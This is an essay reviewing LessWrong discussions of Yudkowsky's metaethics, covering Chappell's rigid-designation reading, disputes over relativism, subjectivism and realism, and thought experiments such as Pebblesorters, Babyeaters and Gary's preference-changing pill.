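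He objected to the role the theory still gave to desire. He thought that two people could share the concept of a reason and disagree fundamentally about what gives anyone a reason, whereas on this theory they would just mean different things. He also found it implausible that people could know, without checking anything, that their own fundamental values are right. More generally, he didn't think preferences should help settle what "right" refers to, so in his view, moving them from the word's meaning into the explanation of why it has that meaning only shifted "the lump under the rug".

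Komponisto, who thought that no theory could be objective enough to satisfy Chappell, replied that people can still be wrong because they can misjudge their own deepest values. Matt_Simpson added that this uncertainty would make people seem to disagree at the deepest level even if they didn't. In a separate exchange under lukeprog's post, Chappell answered that not knowing one's fundamental values doesn't help, because the person would still know that those values are right, whatever they turn out to be. I think this follows from the theory as Chappell states it, and it is an odd thing to be certain of.

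Wei Dai, another regular on the site, objected that Chappell had left out the central idea, computation. In Wei Dai's version, "right" names a particular process of refining moral intuitions, and "promotes X, Y and Z" is roughly what the process would eventually produce. Nobody has run it to the end, so people can disagree about the result and be mistaken, like the Pebblesorters who admired heaps of 91. Chappell granted that this left more room for error, but not the kind he had in mind. He argued that two beings who could finish any calculation instantly still couldn't disagree about fundamental values or be wrong about them.

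### An older argument about disagreement

Orthonormal, a commenter more sympathetic to the theory, pointed out that Yudkowsky had already discussed disagreement in a 2008 post called *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. Chappell replied that he had commented on that post as "Richard4". Orthonormal then quoted the crux of Chappell's old argument, that morality essentially involves "shared standards common to all fully reasonable agents".

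Orthonormal agreed that people would like morality to have this property, but doubted that morality depended on it. If every sane human being shared the relevant standards, moral arguments would work among humans the way people want them to. Orthonormal found that good enough, and saw no reason to give baby-eating aliens a veto over human morality. Chappell said he wasn't giving them one. He would call the aliens unreasonable for wanting to eat babies, though he didn't expect to persuade them.

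He then restated his objection with a human example. Bob opposes abortion, Jane supports it, and no further information would change either one's mind. Yudkowsky's theory seems to imply that they don't really disagree. Later in lukeprog's thread, Chappell compared this to an absurd quarrel in which one person says "I am tall" and another answers "No, I am not tall!" Bob and Jane don't seem to be making that mistake, because each is denying what the other asserts.

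Vladimir_Nesov asked how a disagreement that nothing could resolve, even in principle, differs from two people talking about different subjects. Chappell didn't answer him there. He had said that Bob and Jane are both trying to match their judgements to a standard outside themselves, which is presumably why they would be talking about the same subject. But that explanation works only if "right" already refers to such a standard, and he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether it does.

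### Yudkowsky's own replies

Yudkowsky said the view closest to his in academic philosophy was moral functionalism, also called analytical descriptivism. Functionalists think that a word like "fair" gets its meaning from its place in a network of everyday moral opinions, and refers to whatever ordinary property fits that place.

Yudkowsky himself added that people don't all mean the same facts by "should", which creates "the illusion of disagreement". This is very close to Chappell's account of KillerRichard, which Chappell counted against the theory.

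Yudkowsky explained motivation in the same way. Certain facts move people to act, and people are talking about those facts when they talk about morality. For example, three equally hungry people who worked equally hard for a pie find it compelling that a third each is an equal division, and they call facts of that kind "fairness".

Muehlhauser then listed five statements that he thought he understood. Yudkowsky accepted four of them, including that human values don't reduce to any simple function, and that a person can change their metaethics without changing how they behave from day to day, as Muehlhauser knew from having given up Christianity. Yudkowsky questioned the fifth, "Nothing is fundamentally moral", and asked what it would be like if something were. If nobody could say, he thought the phrase was confused and not merely false. In his view, people had been "looking in the wrong closet",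 rather than looking in the closet of fundamental morality and finding it empty.

He also suspected Muehlhauser of wanting a theory in which an object gains value when somebody values it. He rejected that theory because he thought it made no moral difference whether a paperclip maximiser likes paperclips.

Muehlhauser explained that he meant intrinsic goodness as the philosopher Christine Korsgaard defines it, the goodness a thing has in itself and doesn't get from some other source, and asked whether life and consciousness had it. Yudkowsky answered by asking whether a heap of five pebbles is prime in itself, or prime because something has attached a tag reading PRIME, which could just as well go on a heap of six. Nobody could find the primeness as an extra physical ingredient, or remove it while leaving five pebbles. He said that the awfulness of a murder is intrinsic in exactly that sense,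 though someone could build a mind that cared about the primeness of heaps and not about murder.

The example deals well with the worry that moral facts would need some special stuff to make them true, but it helps less with Chappell's question of how "right" got its reference. Mathematicians can define "prime" in a line, and anyone who learns the definition will pick out the same heaps. Nobody can write down the definition of "right", so it is natural to ask what ties the word to one standard and not another.

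### Which summary did he endorse?

One of Yudkowsky's comments in lukeprog's thread reads, in full, "I endorse the above." He was replying to a user called ata, who had answered some earlier questions from Muehlhauser, and not to Chappell's summary, which was the most popular one.

Ata argued that moral facts are facts about what a particular computation would output, so they belong to the natural world to whatever extent mathematical results do. On this account, caring about what people prefer is an important part of morality, but it isn't the whole of morality or its source. We can expect to find information about morality only in human minds, but that isn't what makes it morality. Instead, Ata wrote, people happen to care about being moral. If "should" meant whatever satisfies an agent's own values, morality would have no content, like the calculator that works out what it will itself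 display.

Muehlhauser was glad that ata seemed to have understood, but said he didn't understand ata's explanation either, though Yudkowsky had endorsed it. He could follow Chappell's summary, which Yudkowsky hadn't endorsed. A commenter called utilitymonster asked Yudkowsky whether Chappell's summary was his view, and Yudkowsky didn't reply in the thread.

The two summaries are compatible on the main point, since neither makes the speaker's desires part of what "right" means. Chappell uses desire to explain why the word picks out this computation and not some other, which ata doesn't explain. One reader thought ata's phrase "happen to care" was misleading, because if everything that humans could care about counts as part of morality, humans could never have cared about something else.

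A later exchange between Chappell and Yudkowsky, part of which appears on the LessWrong page RichardChappell, *All of RichardChappell's Comments + Replies*, is better evidence about Chappell's reading. Chappell again distinguished what a moral word refers to from what fixes its reference. As he understood Yudkowsky, idealised desires fix the reference, but the word refers to the things desired. The writer of the reply, apparently Yudkowsky, answered, "This all does sound good to me", but asked Chappell to say the same thing without the word "reference". He also worried about the idea that there is a story to tell about how moral concepts came to pick out these particular properties, which sounded to him like a story about how the relation "is the next number after" came to pick out the natural numbers.

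Yudkowsky was also tired of hearing that he had merely proposed a rigid-designation theory of morality, and had put a paragraph in his essay to prevent that reading. Chappell thought the paragraph misunderstood rigid designation. Yudkowsky offered to rewrite it to make clear that he wasn't trying to talk about language use or about human brains and desires. He seems to have broadly accepted Chappell's reading but disliked the label, because it drew attention to how people use a word when he wanted them to look at happiness and fairness.

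### Gary and the pill

Muehlhauser asked what justifies a "should," using a man called Gary as his example. Yudkowsky held that when Gary asks what is right, he isn't asking which state of affairs will match the preferences in his brain. His proof was that Gary would refuse a pill that changes his preferences, because the pill wouldn't change what is right.

In lukeprog's thread, the commenter wedrifid argued that the pill doesn't prove the conclusion, though he didn't necessarily reject it. Suppose Gary is asking which state of affairs will match his current preferences. He will still refuse the pill, because it would make him less likely to bring about what he currently wants. His refusal shows only that he isn't trying to have his preferences satisfied regardless of what they are.

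Another commenter, Pfft, suggested the better test of asking Gary whether he now wishes his parents had given him the pill as a child. Presumably he doesn't.

Suppose the pill makes a person want only to watch paint dry, a desire that is easy to satisfy, and that Gary now cares about fairness and fun.

| What Gary means by "right" | Should he take the pill today? | Would it have been good if his parents had given it to him? |
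|---|---|---|
| Whatever satisfies the desires he has at the time | Yes | Yes |
| Whatever satisfies the desires he has today | No | Yes |
| Whatever promotes fairness, fun and so on | No | No |

The answers in the middle row differ because taking the pill this afternoon wouldn't change the desires Gary already has today, but if his parents had given it to him, his desires today would be about paint. If he answers no both times, he can't be using either of the first two meanings.

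Wedrifid answered that "current preferences" should mean wanting certain things to happen regardless of the state of one's own atoms at this or any other time. That gives the right answers, but by judging every case by the things Gary wants, whatever his brain would be like in that case. This makes wedrifid's version hard to tell apart from Yudkowsky's. So wedrifid was right that the original pill proves little, and Pfft's variant does most of what Yudkowsky needed, provided that people answer as he expects.

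### Cake and water

The same distinction came up two years later, when ChrisHallquist (2013) asked *Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?* A commenter, gjm, suggested that Yudkowsky defines "good" by what humans value and then calls the result objective, which many readers take for a word game.

Nshepperd replied with an example in which cake is what humans value. If "good" means "whatever humans value", cake stops being good when people stop valuing it, but if "good" means cake, then cake is good regardless of what anyone values. The same things are good today under both definitions, and the results differ only when somebody imagines people with other tastes. Nshepperd thought that Yudkowsky intended the second kind of definition and that readers kept taking him to mean the first. Gjm agreed, and called his own wording "downright misleading".

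The cake example makes the distinction easy to see, but it also makes "cake is good" sound trivial in a way that "fairness is good" does not. TheAncientGeek, a persistent critic in the thread, asked why people can sensibly wonder whether they value the right things if "good" just refers to what they value. Chappell had put a similar point to Wei Dai in 2011 with the open question argument. On this argument, a person can always agree that an action has a given natural property, including being the output of Yudkowsky's computation, and still ask whether the action is good.

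Nshepperd answered that nobody knows in full detail what they mean by "good" or what their own values are, so nobody can simply compare the two. A question can also feel open when its answer is necessary. The Riemann conjecture, an unproved claim in mathematics, seems as if it could turn out true or false, but it is either necessarily true or necessarily false. This weakens the open question argument but gives no positive reason to think that good and human values are the same thing.

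Hallquist used his own example against a commenter called Jack, who thought that moral sentences are about people's attitudes. Hallquist compared this to thinking that sentences about water are about English speakers, because they determine what the word "water" means. If they all began to use "water" to mean gin, the liquid in rivers would not change.

Jack said he understood this but thought the same could be done with any concept. Some mathematical function presumably describes everything that Hallquist finds funny, and "funny" could name that function. He couldn't see why morality should then count as objective unless every concept did. I think Jack is right about how much the example establishes. It shows how a word can get its meaning from its speakers without being about them, but that is as true of "funny" as of "right".

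Jack also questioned the need for a separate notion of "good", since nobody could define it and everybody kept checking human values to find out what it included. "Why bother with the middle man?" he asked. Nshepperd answered that people who valued cake would want a word for it, if only to tell plans that lead to cake from plans that don't, and that having the word requires no Platonic form of cake. Jack had no objection to the word so long as everyone understood that people had created goodness, not discovered it in the world.

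This fails as an objection to extra entities, because happiness and fairness exist whether or not anyone calls them good. But Jack was right about how we check moral claims, and ata had said much the same about where information on morality comes from. A doctor likewise learns about a fever from a thermometer without supposing that the fever is a fact about thermometers. The doctor can check one thermometer against another, however, while on Yudkowsky's view nobody can check human values as a whole against any other measure of goodness.

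Tyrrell_McAllister suggested a reading in which "good" means roughly what humanity's actual present values would approve of once extrapolated, that is, after more learning and longer thought. "Good" still describes human values on this reading, but its meaning doesn't shift when someone imagines people with different ones. A Gary who used the word this way, about his own values, would refuse the pill and be glad that his parents never gave it to him. So neither pill case settles whether the word is a name for fairness and fun or a description tied to people's actual values. Gary's reason for his answer might settle it, and he would probably mention fairness before his brain.

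### A reader whose judgements did change

All of this depends on people judging imagined cases by their present standards, which Jack thought they mostly do. He argued that much moral language works like a rigid designator, which hides the history of people's moral beliefs. This is why, he thought, someone who imagines preferring the murder of children doesn't conclude that murdering children would then be moral. Jack could therefore accept rigid designation as an account of how people talk about morality and still think that this talk comes from their attitudes.

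Byrnema, a commenter in the *Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?* thread, quoted him and reported the opposite: "For whatever reason, I feel like my morality changes under counterfactuals." If asked to imagine that killing babies was inherently right, byrnema said, it immediately seemed that doing so would be right. Hallquist asked whether byrnema was really imagining a coherent possibility, since a person can also say "imagine that p and not-p". Byrnema replied that it was easy to imagine, and asked whether it wouldn't be right to kill babies who were going to suffer, or baby mosquitoes carrying malaria.

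Those examples don't count against Yudkowsky, because they change the circumstances, and his standard takes suffering and disease into account. Imagining that killing is right doesn't test the theory either, because it stipulates the answer. But byrnema then imagined feeling about human babies the way people feel about malarial mosquitoes, with no change in the babies, and saw no contradiction in having that value. This does bear on the theory, though byrnema also doubted having any ultimate values without an objective morality, so it is hard to say exactly what changed.

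Hallquist assumes in his question that "right" already names a fixed standard, but byrnema's report gives reason to doubt this. Whether it does depends partly on how people use the word, and one reader's usage is weak evidence of that. Jack's remark about what people feel and Yudkowsky's confidence about Gary are also weak evidence, because neither Jack nor Yudkowsky had surveyed speakers.

### Was rigid designation a trick?

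Muehlhauser found Chappell's summary clear, but it made him suspicious. He wondered whether treating moral words as rigid designators was a kind of "trick", perhaps unintended, that let the words keep absolutist connotations that no longer applied as Yudkowsky used them.

The case of KillerRichard shows why he might think so. Chappell can say that murder would be wrong even if he wanted to kill, but KillerRichard can say, just as truly in his own language, that murder would be right even if he were kind. Rigid designation makes both verdicts equally independent of changes in the speaker's desires. Most people who say that murder is wrong whatever anyone wants probably also mean that the murderer has got something wrong, which rigid designation doesn't establish.

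Komponisto replied to Chappell that if no theory could justify the absolutist connotations, it is unfair to blame Yudkowsky's for failing to. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't show that the words are harmless. Chappell responded that this argument gave no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's view to error theory. In ChrisHallquist's 2013 thread, komponisto was himself puzzled that Yudkowsky seemed to treat rigid designation as the important issue. He would have expected Yudkowsky to stress the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal.

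The question of whether to keep the word came up in 2011 in a joke by a commenter called lessdazed, who recalled learning as a child that the tooth fairy had been their mother all along. Chappell answered that lessdazed had really learned that there was no tooth fairy and that their mother had left the coins. He thought that saying morality exists as a computation was much like saying the tooth fairy exists as one's mother. The comparison is a little unfair, because children who stop believing in the tooth fairy give up nearly everything they believed about her. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's theory can still believe that murder is wrong, for the same reasons as before, and gives up only the idea that every possible mind has reason to agree.

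Still, that idea matters to many people, and the word continues to suggest it. TheOtherDave, who took part in both threads, admitted the rhetorical value of claiming that an AI does good rather than that it implements what people currently value. Yudkowsky had said openly in 2008 that he couldn't offer a morality binding on every mind, so it would be unfair to accuse him of hiding this. Muehlhauser's suspicion seems right about the effect on readers, and he was careful not to allege intent.

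Later in the thread he started as lukeprog, Muehlhauser tried restating Yudkowsky's view without moral words, and suggested that Yudkowsky might have done better not to build the series around the meaning of "right". In Muehlhauser's version, people care about things like peace, love and discovery rather than whatever their brains happen to reward, so they would object to being rewired to enjoy only sitting in a jar.

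## Was the view relativism under another name?

Yudkowsky kept the moral words that Muehlhauser's restatement leaves out, and readers disagreed about what to call the resulting view. Many who called it relativism had understood him well enough. They accepted that "right" rigidly names one standard, which would stay the same even if human brains changed, but still thought the label fitted.

Yudkowsky rejected the label in a comment under *The Bedrock of Morality: Arbitrary?*, another of the 2008 posts. On the standard definition he discussed, relativists think that moral terms depend only on social convention and personal preference. Two societies could then know all the same facts and still fundamentally disagree about what one ought to do, with no independent standard to settle it. Yudkowsky said this wasn't his view, because humans and Pebblesorters don't disagree. Humans follow one standard,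 "ought", and Pebblesorters follow another, which he called "p-ought". To disagree, they would need conflicting beliefs about the same thing, and humans don't dispute which heaps are prime.

He added that humans are better than Pebblesorters. He thought this was the objective answer to the question people mean by "Is it better?", as opposed to "Is it more xyblz?", though he didn't think it was written into the universe.

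This means his view doesn't fit the definition as worded, but it may still be relativist. Someone who thinks that "polygamy is wrong" means "polygamy breaks my society's rules" will also say that people from two societies only seem to contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Gilbert Harman, who would relativise a moral utterance to a context that speaker and audience share. Humans and Pebblesorters presumably share no such context. So a relativist can agree that they aren't disagreeing, and Yudkowsky needed another way to distinguish his view from relativism.

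In ChrisHallquist's 2013 thread, a commenter called Shmi couldn't see in what sense the *Bedrock* post made morality objective, even after rereading it repeatedly. Vaniver compared two objective facts, that the Parthenon has 46 outer columns and that 15 × 2 + 8 × 2 is 46. The builders could have chosen a different number of columns, but the sum couldn't have come out differently. Vaniver thought human values were like the number of columns, since a visiting Pebblesorter could study and record them, and suspected that Yudkowsky was wrongly treating them like the sum.

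If "right" names a fixed standard, the fact that humans care about it is contingent, like the number of columns, because evolution might have gone another way. But the fact that the standard favours pulling a child off the tracks is necessary, like the sum, and this is the only necessity Yudkowsky's view requires.

### Komponisto's charge

In the 2010 thread *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, komponisto said that he and Yudkowsky held the same view and that the general public called it relativism. He considered it relativist because it referred explicitly to particular agents, namely humans. He recalled that people had objected to the 2008 posts because Yudkowsky so vigorously denied being a relativist, and that Yudkowsky had thought they were attacking the theory itself.

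Yudkowsky answered, "I agree that this constitutes relativism, and deny that I am a relativist." The word "this" meant komponisto's description. Yudkowsky agreed that a theory which referred to humans in that way would be relativist, but he denied that his own theory did so.

Komponisto had also raised what he called the chauvinism objection. Yudkowsky's imaginary Babyeaters, aliens who eat their young, prefer one thing and humans prefer another, so why should humans do what humans prefer? Komponisto thought the correct answer was "because that's what we prefer". He could see why people disliked this answer, since it seems to let human cultures override one another whenever their values differ.

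Yudkowsky gave a different answer, that children should live and be happy and have fun. This answer doesn't mention humans. Such considerations move humans, which is a physical fact about them, but he didn't count this fact among the considerations. He said he would be a relativist if he thought this fact helped to make saving babies right, because he would then have to add that eating babies would be right if people wanted to eat them.

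Komponisto replied that he understood all this. He objected that "right" names one very specific and complicated computation out of a vast number, and that Yudkowsky had found it by looking at human brains and liking what was there. He granted that the Babyeaters would get the wrong answer if they did the same with their own brains. But no neutral argument would interest them in rightness, and he thought that was enough to make morality relative.

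This test for relativism is too broad, because no argument moves every possible mind about physics either. Eugine_Nier made that point in ChrisHallquist's thread. Ishaan answered that rational agents ought to converge on physics, and Eugine_Nier replied that this was only because people build it into the definition of a rational agent. Another commenter there suggested a real difference between physics and morality. If two groups go to war over physics, the group whose physics is closer to the truth will tend to win, but in a war over morality everyone dies and nobody learns anything. That seems roughly right. A paperclip maximiser with bad physics will make fewer paperclips, but its indifference to morality doesn't make it do any worse by its own standard.

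Komponisto's most useful remark was that only Yudkowsky's "metamorality" depended on humans, not his morality. A machine programmed with the right standard could apply it without referring to human beings, though its programmers would have had to consult their own brains to know which standard to give it. Yudkowsky had said much the same when he distinguished what causes a word to refer to something from what justifies an act. By this stage the two seem to have agreed about the theory.

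A commenter in the 2010 thread concluded that the dispute was "largely a matter of definition". A relativist calls any logic a morality if it compels some agent who has fully reflected, while Yudkowsky reserves the word for the logic that in fact compels humans. If humans had evolved to eat babies, the relativist would say that eating babies was right by their morality, and Yudkowsky would say that they had no interest in morality. Both would predict the same behavior, and both are horrified by it.

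The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relativism classifies its varieties by what is relative and to what. For Yudkowsky, what a speaker refers to by "right" depends on the speaker, and so does whether moral considerations motivate them. But once someone has made a moral claim, its truth doesn't depend on who is judging it. This distinction explains why neither Komponisto nor Yudkowsky gave way, since Komponisto was focusing on reference and motivation while Yudkowsky was focusing on truth.

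### Spaniards and winged aliens

Yudkowsky's position needs some way to tell a mistranslation from a disagreement. He had said that a computer would be wrong to translate the Babyeaters' word as "morality". A critic in *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions* parodied this reasoning by arguing that morality is about protecting freedoms, so Spaniards must be talking about something else, which we might call "familydutyhonoring". But *ética* means ethics, and the critic thought the Babyeaters' word should likewise be translated as "morality".

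This is a good objection to the argument from translation. Translators seem to match moral words largely by what people use them for, such as praising, blaming and deciding what to do, without first checking that both peoples approve of the same things. The objection is weaker against the theory as a whole, because Spaniards and English speakers share most of their values, and Yudkowsky was reluctant to say that two humans in a moral argument are talking about different things.

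Another participant invented a species called the Zaee, who can fly from early childhood. They think it is seriously wrong for a mother to go on raising her son once he is ready to fly, so she must hand him to a friend or swap children with someone in the same position. The Zaee agree that the rule doesn't bind humans, whose children can't fly. In most other respects they think as humans do, and a Zaee brain in a human body would grow up quirky but sane. The participant asked whether the Zaee were "interested in morality" or in something else that happens to overlap with it. It's hard to see what would make either answer correct. Yudkowsky's vocabulary works well for Pebblesorters, whose values have nothing in common with ours, but it is harder to apply to aliens who resemble us more.

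### "Pebblesorters think prime heaps are good"

Ishaan wrote the top-scoring comment in ChrisHallquist's 2013 thread. He thought readers were confused because Yudkowsky made definite moral claims while denying that any argument compels every mind, and that seeing how Yudkowsky used "good" would clear up their confusion. In a follow-up, Ishaan distinguished two senses of the word.

In Yudkowsky's sense, everyone who uses "good" correctly is referring to the standard that human values converge on. In the other sense, each agent has its own good, which is roughly its preferences about how everyone ought to act. For example, Ishaan likes sugar and doesn't mind if you don't, but he couldn't be friends with someone who didn't think love was good. A Pebblesorter can have a morality in this second sense. A good Pebblesorter wants as many prime heaps as possible, whoever builds them. A selfish one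 hoards pebbles to build more heaps itself, and an evil one knowingly builds heaps that aren't prime.

The two senses give different verdicts on the same sentences:

| Sentence | "Good" as fixed by human values | "Good" as indexed to each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pebblesorters think prime heaps are good | False. They have no opinion that prime heaps promote love or fairness, and wouldn't care. | True. Their own standard for how everyone should act favours prime heaps. |
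| Prime heaps are good | False, or at best true by accident | True by the Pebblesorters' standard, false by the human one |
| Pebblesorters care about being good | False | True of the good ones |

The Pebblesorters build the same heaps for the same reasons in every column, and a human watching them would predict the same behaviour whichever column she preferred. Ishaan concluded that the whole confusion was semantic, like the old argument over whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it.

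He was right about these sentences. Gjm described the theory as relativism plus "terminological games". He withdrew his summary after the cake example, but the phrase still fairly describes how the theory sounds to someone who hears "good" in the second sense.

Some critics thought the choice of sense hid a question. One wrote in the 2010 thread that it only pushed the problem back a level: if morality is one thing and babyeating another, how should anyone choose between them? A commenter answered on Yudkowsky's behalf that one should obviously choose morality, since "should" is just "morality" as a verb. The critic had already said that this made him a moral realist, a babyeating realist and a "normative judgement anti-realist". The last label means that there is no standard outside both by which an undecided mind could choose between them, a point that Yudkowsky's wording makes hard to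 express. Yudkowsky agreed, and had argued for it since *No Universally Compelling Arguments*.

A later commenter in the same thread complained that the sequence was "written in character (as a human)", and that something called metaethics shouldn't be. Seen from outside, each kind of agent has its own value system, and a Pebblesorter can say there is one correct value system just as a human can. Someone replied that people always write in character, and that an author who gives "morality" a special neutral meaning is no longer writing about morality. Both have a point, and the answer may be for writers to say whether they are speaking as humans or describing values from outside. Yudkowsky did both, often within a paragraph. He says "Humans are better than Pebblesorters" as a human, but "Pebblesorters would not find this compelling" describes both species from outside. A reader who thinks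 the first statement is also made from outside will think he has claimed far more than he has.

### Ice cream and Caesar

Rob Bensinger, replying to Ishaan, couldn't see why anyone was confused. He thought Yudkowsky viewed ethics as most people view aesthetics, as a body of facts that anyone can study but that make "ineliminable reference" to the preferences in particular brains. His example was his own preference for vanilla ice cream over chocolate. He can't change it at will, it has physical causes, and there are definite facts about it, but no argument could make every possible mind like vanilla.

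The comparison explains how a preference can be real without being universal, but it attributes to Yudkowsky a position he had rejected. In 2010 he agreed that a theory whose moral facts refer to humans is relativist, but insisted that the moral facts in his theory did not. He thought "murder is wrong" was about murder, whereas "vanilla is nicer" is usually understood to be about the speaker's taste.

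Taste does help to show which kind of relativism is at issue. The article *Is it all relative* contrasts an interesting kind, on which a single claim can be true for one person and false for another, with a boring kind that everyone accepts. In the boring kind, "I like sausages" can be true when one person says it and false when another does, because each is talking about himself. The difference between a human's "right" and a Pebblesorter's is closer to the boring kind, since they use the same word, or its supposed translation, to make different claims. Yudkowsky denied the interesting kind, and komponisto never accused him of it.

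Jack preferred to call the view subjectivism. He thought that people on LessWrong were playing word games to avoid that name, perhaps because they had spent too long arguing with theists or had come to dislike moral relativists. He said that a species of animal on Earth has partly ordered preferences about how the world should be and how similar animals should act, and that its English-speaking members call these preferences "morality".

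TheAncientGeek objected that subjectivism makes moral truth vary from one individual to the next, so it couldn't describe a morality that all humans share. Jack said this confused whether morality depends on minds with whether it varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports him with the example of a subjectivist for whom "X is good" means "Caesar approves of X". On that view, what is good is the same in Rome and in Gaul. Truth can also vary without depending on anyone's opinion, as when John is tall for a man but short for a professional basketball player.

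So Yudkowsky could be a subjectivist without being a relativist, and Jack read him roughly that way. On Jack's reading, moral judgements are about the attitudes people would have if they were perfectly rational and fully informed, and Jack thought these might be much the same for everyone. He admitted that he might be reading his own view into Yudkowsky's. To some extent he probably was, because strict subjectivism requires that these attitudes make moral claims true, whereas on Chappell's reading they only explain what "right" refers to.

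### Was he a realist?

Commenters had as much trouble with the word "realist". In the 2010 thread, one complained that Yudkowsky had called his theory realism when his critics would call it anti-realism. Another asked where he had done so. Yudkowsky's own term was "cognitivism", and when other people said "realism" he was careful to define it to match. The first commenter conceded the error and reworded the complaint.

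In ChrisHallquist's thread, Douglas_Knight wrote that Yudkowsky loudly claimed to be a cognitivist and "quietly equivocates on realism". He meant this as a defence, since he thought philosophers used "realist" so inconsistently that Yudkowsky did well to avoid the word. Still, he would have preferred Yudkowsky to reject the question openly.

Jack denied the inconsistency and pointed to several encyclopedia articles by different writers, all of which make cognitivism part of the definition of realism. He was right about that, but the dispute was over whether a realist could also be a subjectivist. Jack said the usual definition rules this out, because realists believe in moral facts that don't depend on minds. Douglas_Knight replied that, according to the Stanford encyclopedia's entry on anti-realism, subjectivism counts as a form of realism for the philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, who wrote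 the same encyclopedia's entry on realism. Jack answered that everybody treats this view as non-standard, and that a reader can still tell from a single paragraph what Sayre-McCord thinks. The terminology is less settled than Jack had suggested, but Sayre-McCord explains how he uses it, and Jack wanted Yudkowsky to do the same.

The LessWrong wiki calls Yudkowsky a cognitivist but not a realist, which doesn't settle whether his view was relativism. As Jack had explained in 2013, on the standard scheme a cognitivist who isn't a realist must be either a subjectivist or an error theorist. Yudkowsky rejected both descriptions. The wiki also places him closest to moral functionalism, as he had done himself, but philosophers usually count that as a naturalistic kind of realism.

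The wiki withholds the label on the grounds that Yudkowsky denies that moral sentences refer to facts about the world. But in 2010 he had defended calling moral truths facts. He thought a claim could be true because of physical events, logical implication, or a mixture of the two, and he placed basic moral truths in the logical part. The wiki has a reasonable point if "the world" means only physical events, but not if it includes logical facts.

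One exchange in *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions* was about more than labels. A commenter imagined finding the shortest route to work by picturing a map. The calculation happens in the commuter's head, but it is about the city. The commenter suggested that moral realism is the view that the question of which moral premises to accept is likewise about something outside the head. The commenter compared Yudkowsky to a man who is told that his city is imaginary and replies that there is still a fact about what his calculation will output.

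Yudkowsky asked where these further facts could be, and whether there was a stone tablet somewhere that he could scrawl graffiti on to change the nature of rationality. The commenter compared them to the answer to P = NP, the unsolved question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mathematicians who failed to settle it with one set of axioms would try another, so the question doesn't seem to be about any particular axioms. Yudkowsky replied that people use axioms to pick out a subject such as the integers in the first place, and that morality might be the same sort of subject.

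Whether there is a standard for moral inquiry beyond human concerns is a real question, and no choice of vocabulary settles it. The commenter thought such a standard unlikely but couldn't rule it out, and Yudkowsky's account doesn't need one. Their quarrel over "realist" was mostly about whether someone who doubts that such a standard exists should use the word.

### A definition of his own?

TheAncientGeek asked Ishaan whether aliens could have love and pleasure, or whether good was a purely human concept. Ishaan said aliens might have love the way they might have legs, and might just as easily not. TheAncientGeek then asked why anyone would define morality by reference to humans if aliens had love too, and Ishaan didn't reply. In about 2021 a user called TAG, whose initials suggest the same person, made a more general complaint. TAG said that if Ishaan had explained Yudkowsky correctly,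 Yudkowsky was arguing from a definition, something he hates when other people do, and that the definition wasn't even a common one.

Yudkowsky's definition lets him say that humans are better than Pebblesorters and that he isn't a relativist. It gives Pebblesorters no reason to change, and he never pretended that it did. He also doesn't draw a conclusion about the world from it, which is when argument by definition is at its worst.

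But he does need the definition to describe what people already mean, and the evidence for that is mixed. His best example is that ordinary people think it wrong to sneak into Jane's tent and steal her water-gourd, and they aren't thinking of human brains when they say so. But a commenter in the 2010 thread noticed that people will say female genital mutilation is "moral to Sudanese people" and then start to stammer. They are using the indexed sense, even if it embarrasses them. So Yudkowsky didn't invent his sense of the word, contrary to what TAG implies, but he was wrong if he thought it was the only one in use.

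"Should" causes Yudkowsky more difficulty. Suppose a human says to a Babyeater, "We should sign a treaty banning antimatter weapons." On his definition, this means that morality favours the treaty, which the Babyeater can accept without having any interest in signing. One defender suggested saying "Let us sign this treaty" instead, since signing could be the right thing for the humans and the babyeating thing for the Babyeaters. The critic agreed that the speaker meant this, but thought "we should sign" was the natural way to say it and saw no reason to give up that wording for a theory.

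Another reply was that "should" has a second sense, concerning rationality, in which both parties should sign. Someone pointed out that anyone who makes this reply must accept moral externalism, the view that morality can require something of an agent that reason doesn't. That view isn't absurd, and Yudkowsky could hardly avoid it after saying that a paperclip maximiser that ignores morality need not have made any mistake.

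## Whose values fix the meaning of "right"?

Nobody expects Babyeaters or Pebblesorters to share human values, so Yudkowsky can easily say that they and humans aren't disagreeing about what is right. That claim is harder to defend when it is about two humans. If somebody's values explain why "right" names one standard and not another, those values could be the speaker's own or those of humanity in general. The 2008 posts support both answers.

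### "My" values and "our" values

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky often writes as though each speaker has a separate standard. He says that the computation "right" refers to includes the arguments that "would sway me if I heard them", and that "only upon me is it written". But he also writes as though people share a standard. He tells the reader that this computation "happens to be the same thing that labels things right in your own brain", and recalls discovering that "there was no foundation but humanity".

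Yudkowsky comes closest to addressing the question when he discusses people who disagree. He sees "much cause to hope for overlap and coherence" among neurologically intact humans, because their brains are built alike and they all argue from ideas like symmetry and simplicity. But he would tell a psychopath who demands the whole of a pie that three people found together that fairness means a third each, whatever anyone thinks is fair. This reply fits either reading, since he could be speaking for humanity or just using the word in his own sense.

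One sentence in the post seems to have changed after publication. Two early commenters, Robin Hanson and Marcello, quoted it as referring to "our" present values and what "we" would think after hearing all the arguments, but the version now online has "my" and "I". The singular favours the individual reading, though "we" could have meant each of us separately.

### A quarrel about punishment

Suppose Tom and Ines are arguing about a man who committed a murder fifty years ago. He is now frail and harmless, and nobody else would ever hear of his punishment, so it couldn't deter anyone. Tom thinks he should still suffer for what he did. Ines thinks it would be wrong to hurt him when it does no good. Suppose they both learn every relevant fact and hear every argument, and neither changes their mind.

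| Whose values fix "right" and "wrong" | Tom: "Punishing him would be right" | Ines: "Punishing him would be wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Each speaker's own | True | True |
| Humanity's, if they favour punishment | True | False |
| Humanity's, if they oppose it | False | True |
| Humanity's, if they don't settle the matter | False | False |

On the individual reading, Tom and Ines are talking past each other, while on the shared reading they are talking about the same thing and at least one of them is mistaken. Most people would describe the quarrel in the second way. But if humanity's values oppose the punishment, the shared reading implies that Tom is wrong about what is right even though no argument could convince him of it. This is awkward because Yudkowsky had introduced the standard as including the arguments that would sway the speaker. The shared reading also requires an explanation of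 how the values of people as different as Tom and Ines combine into one standard.

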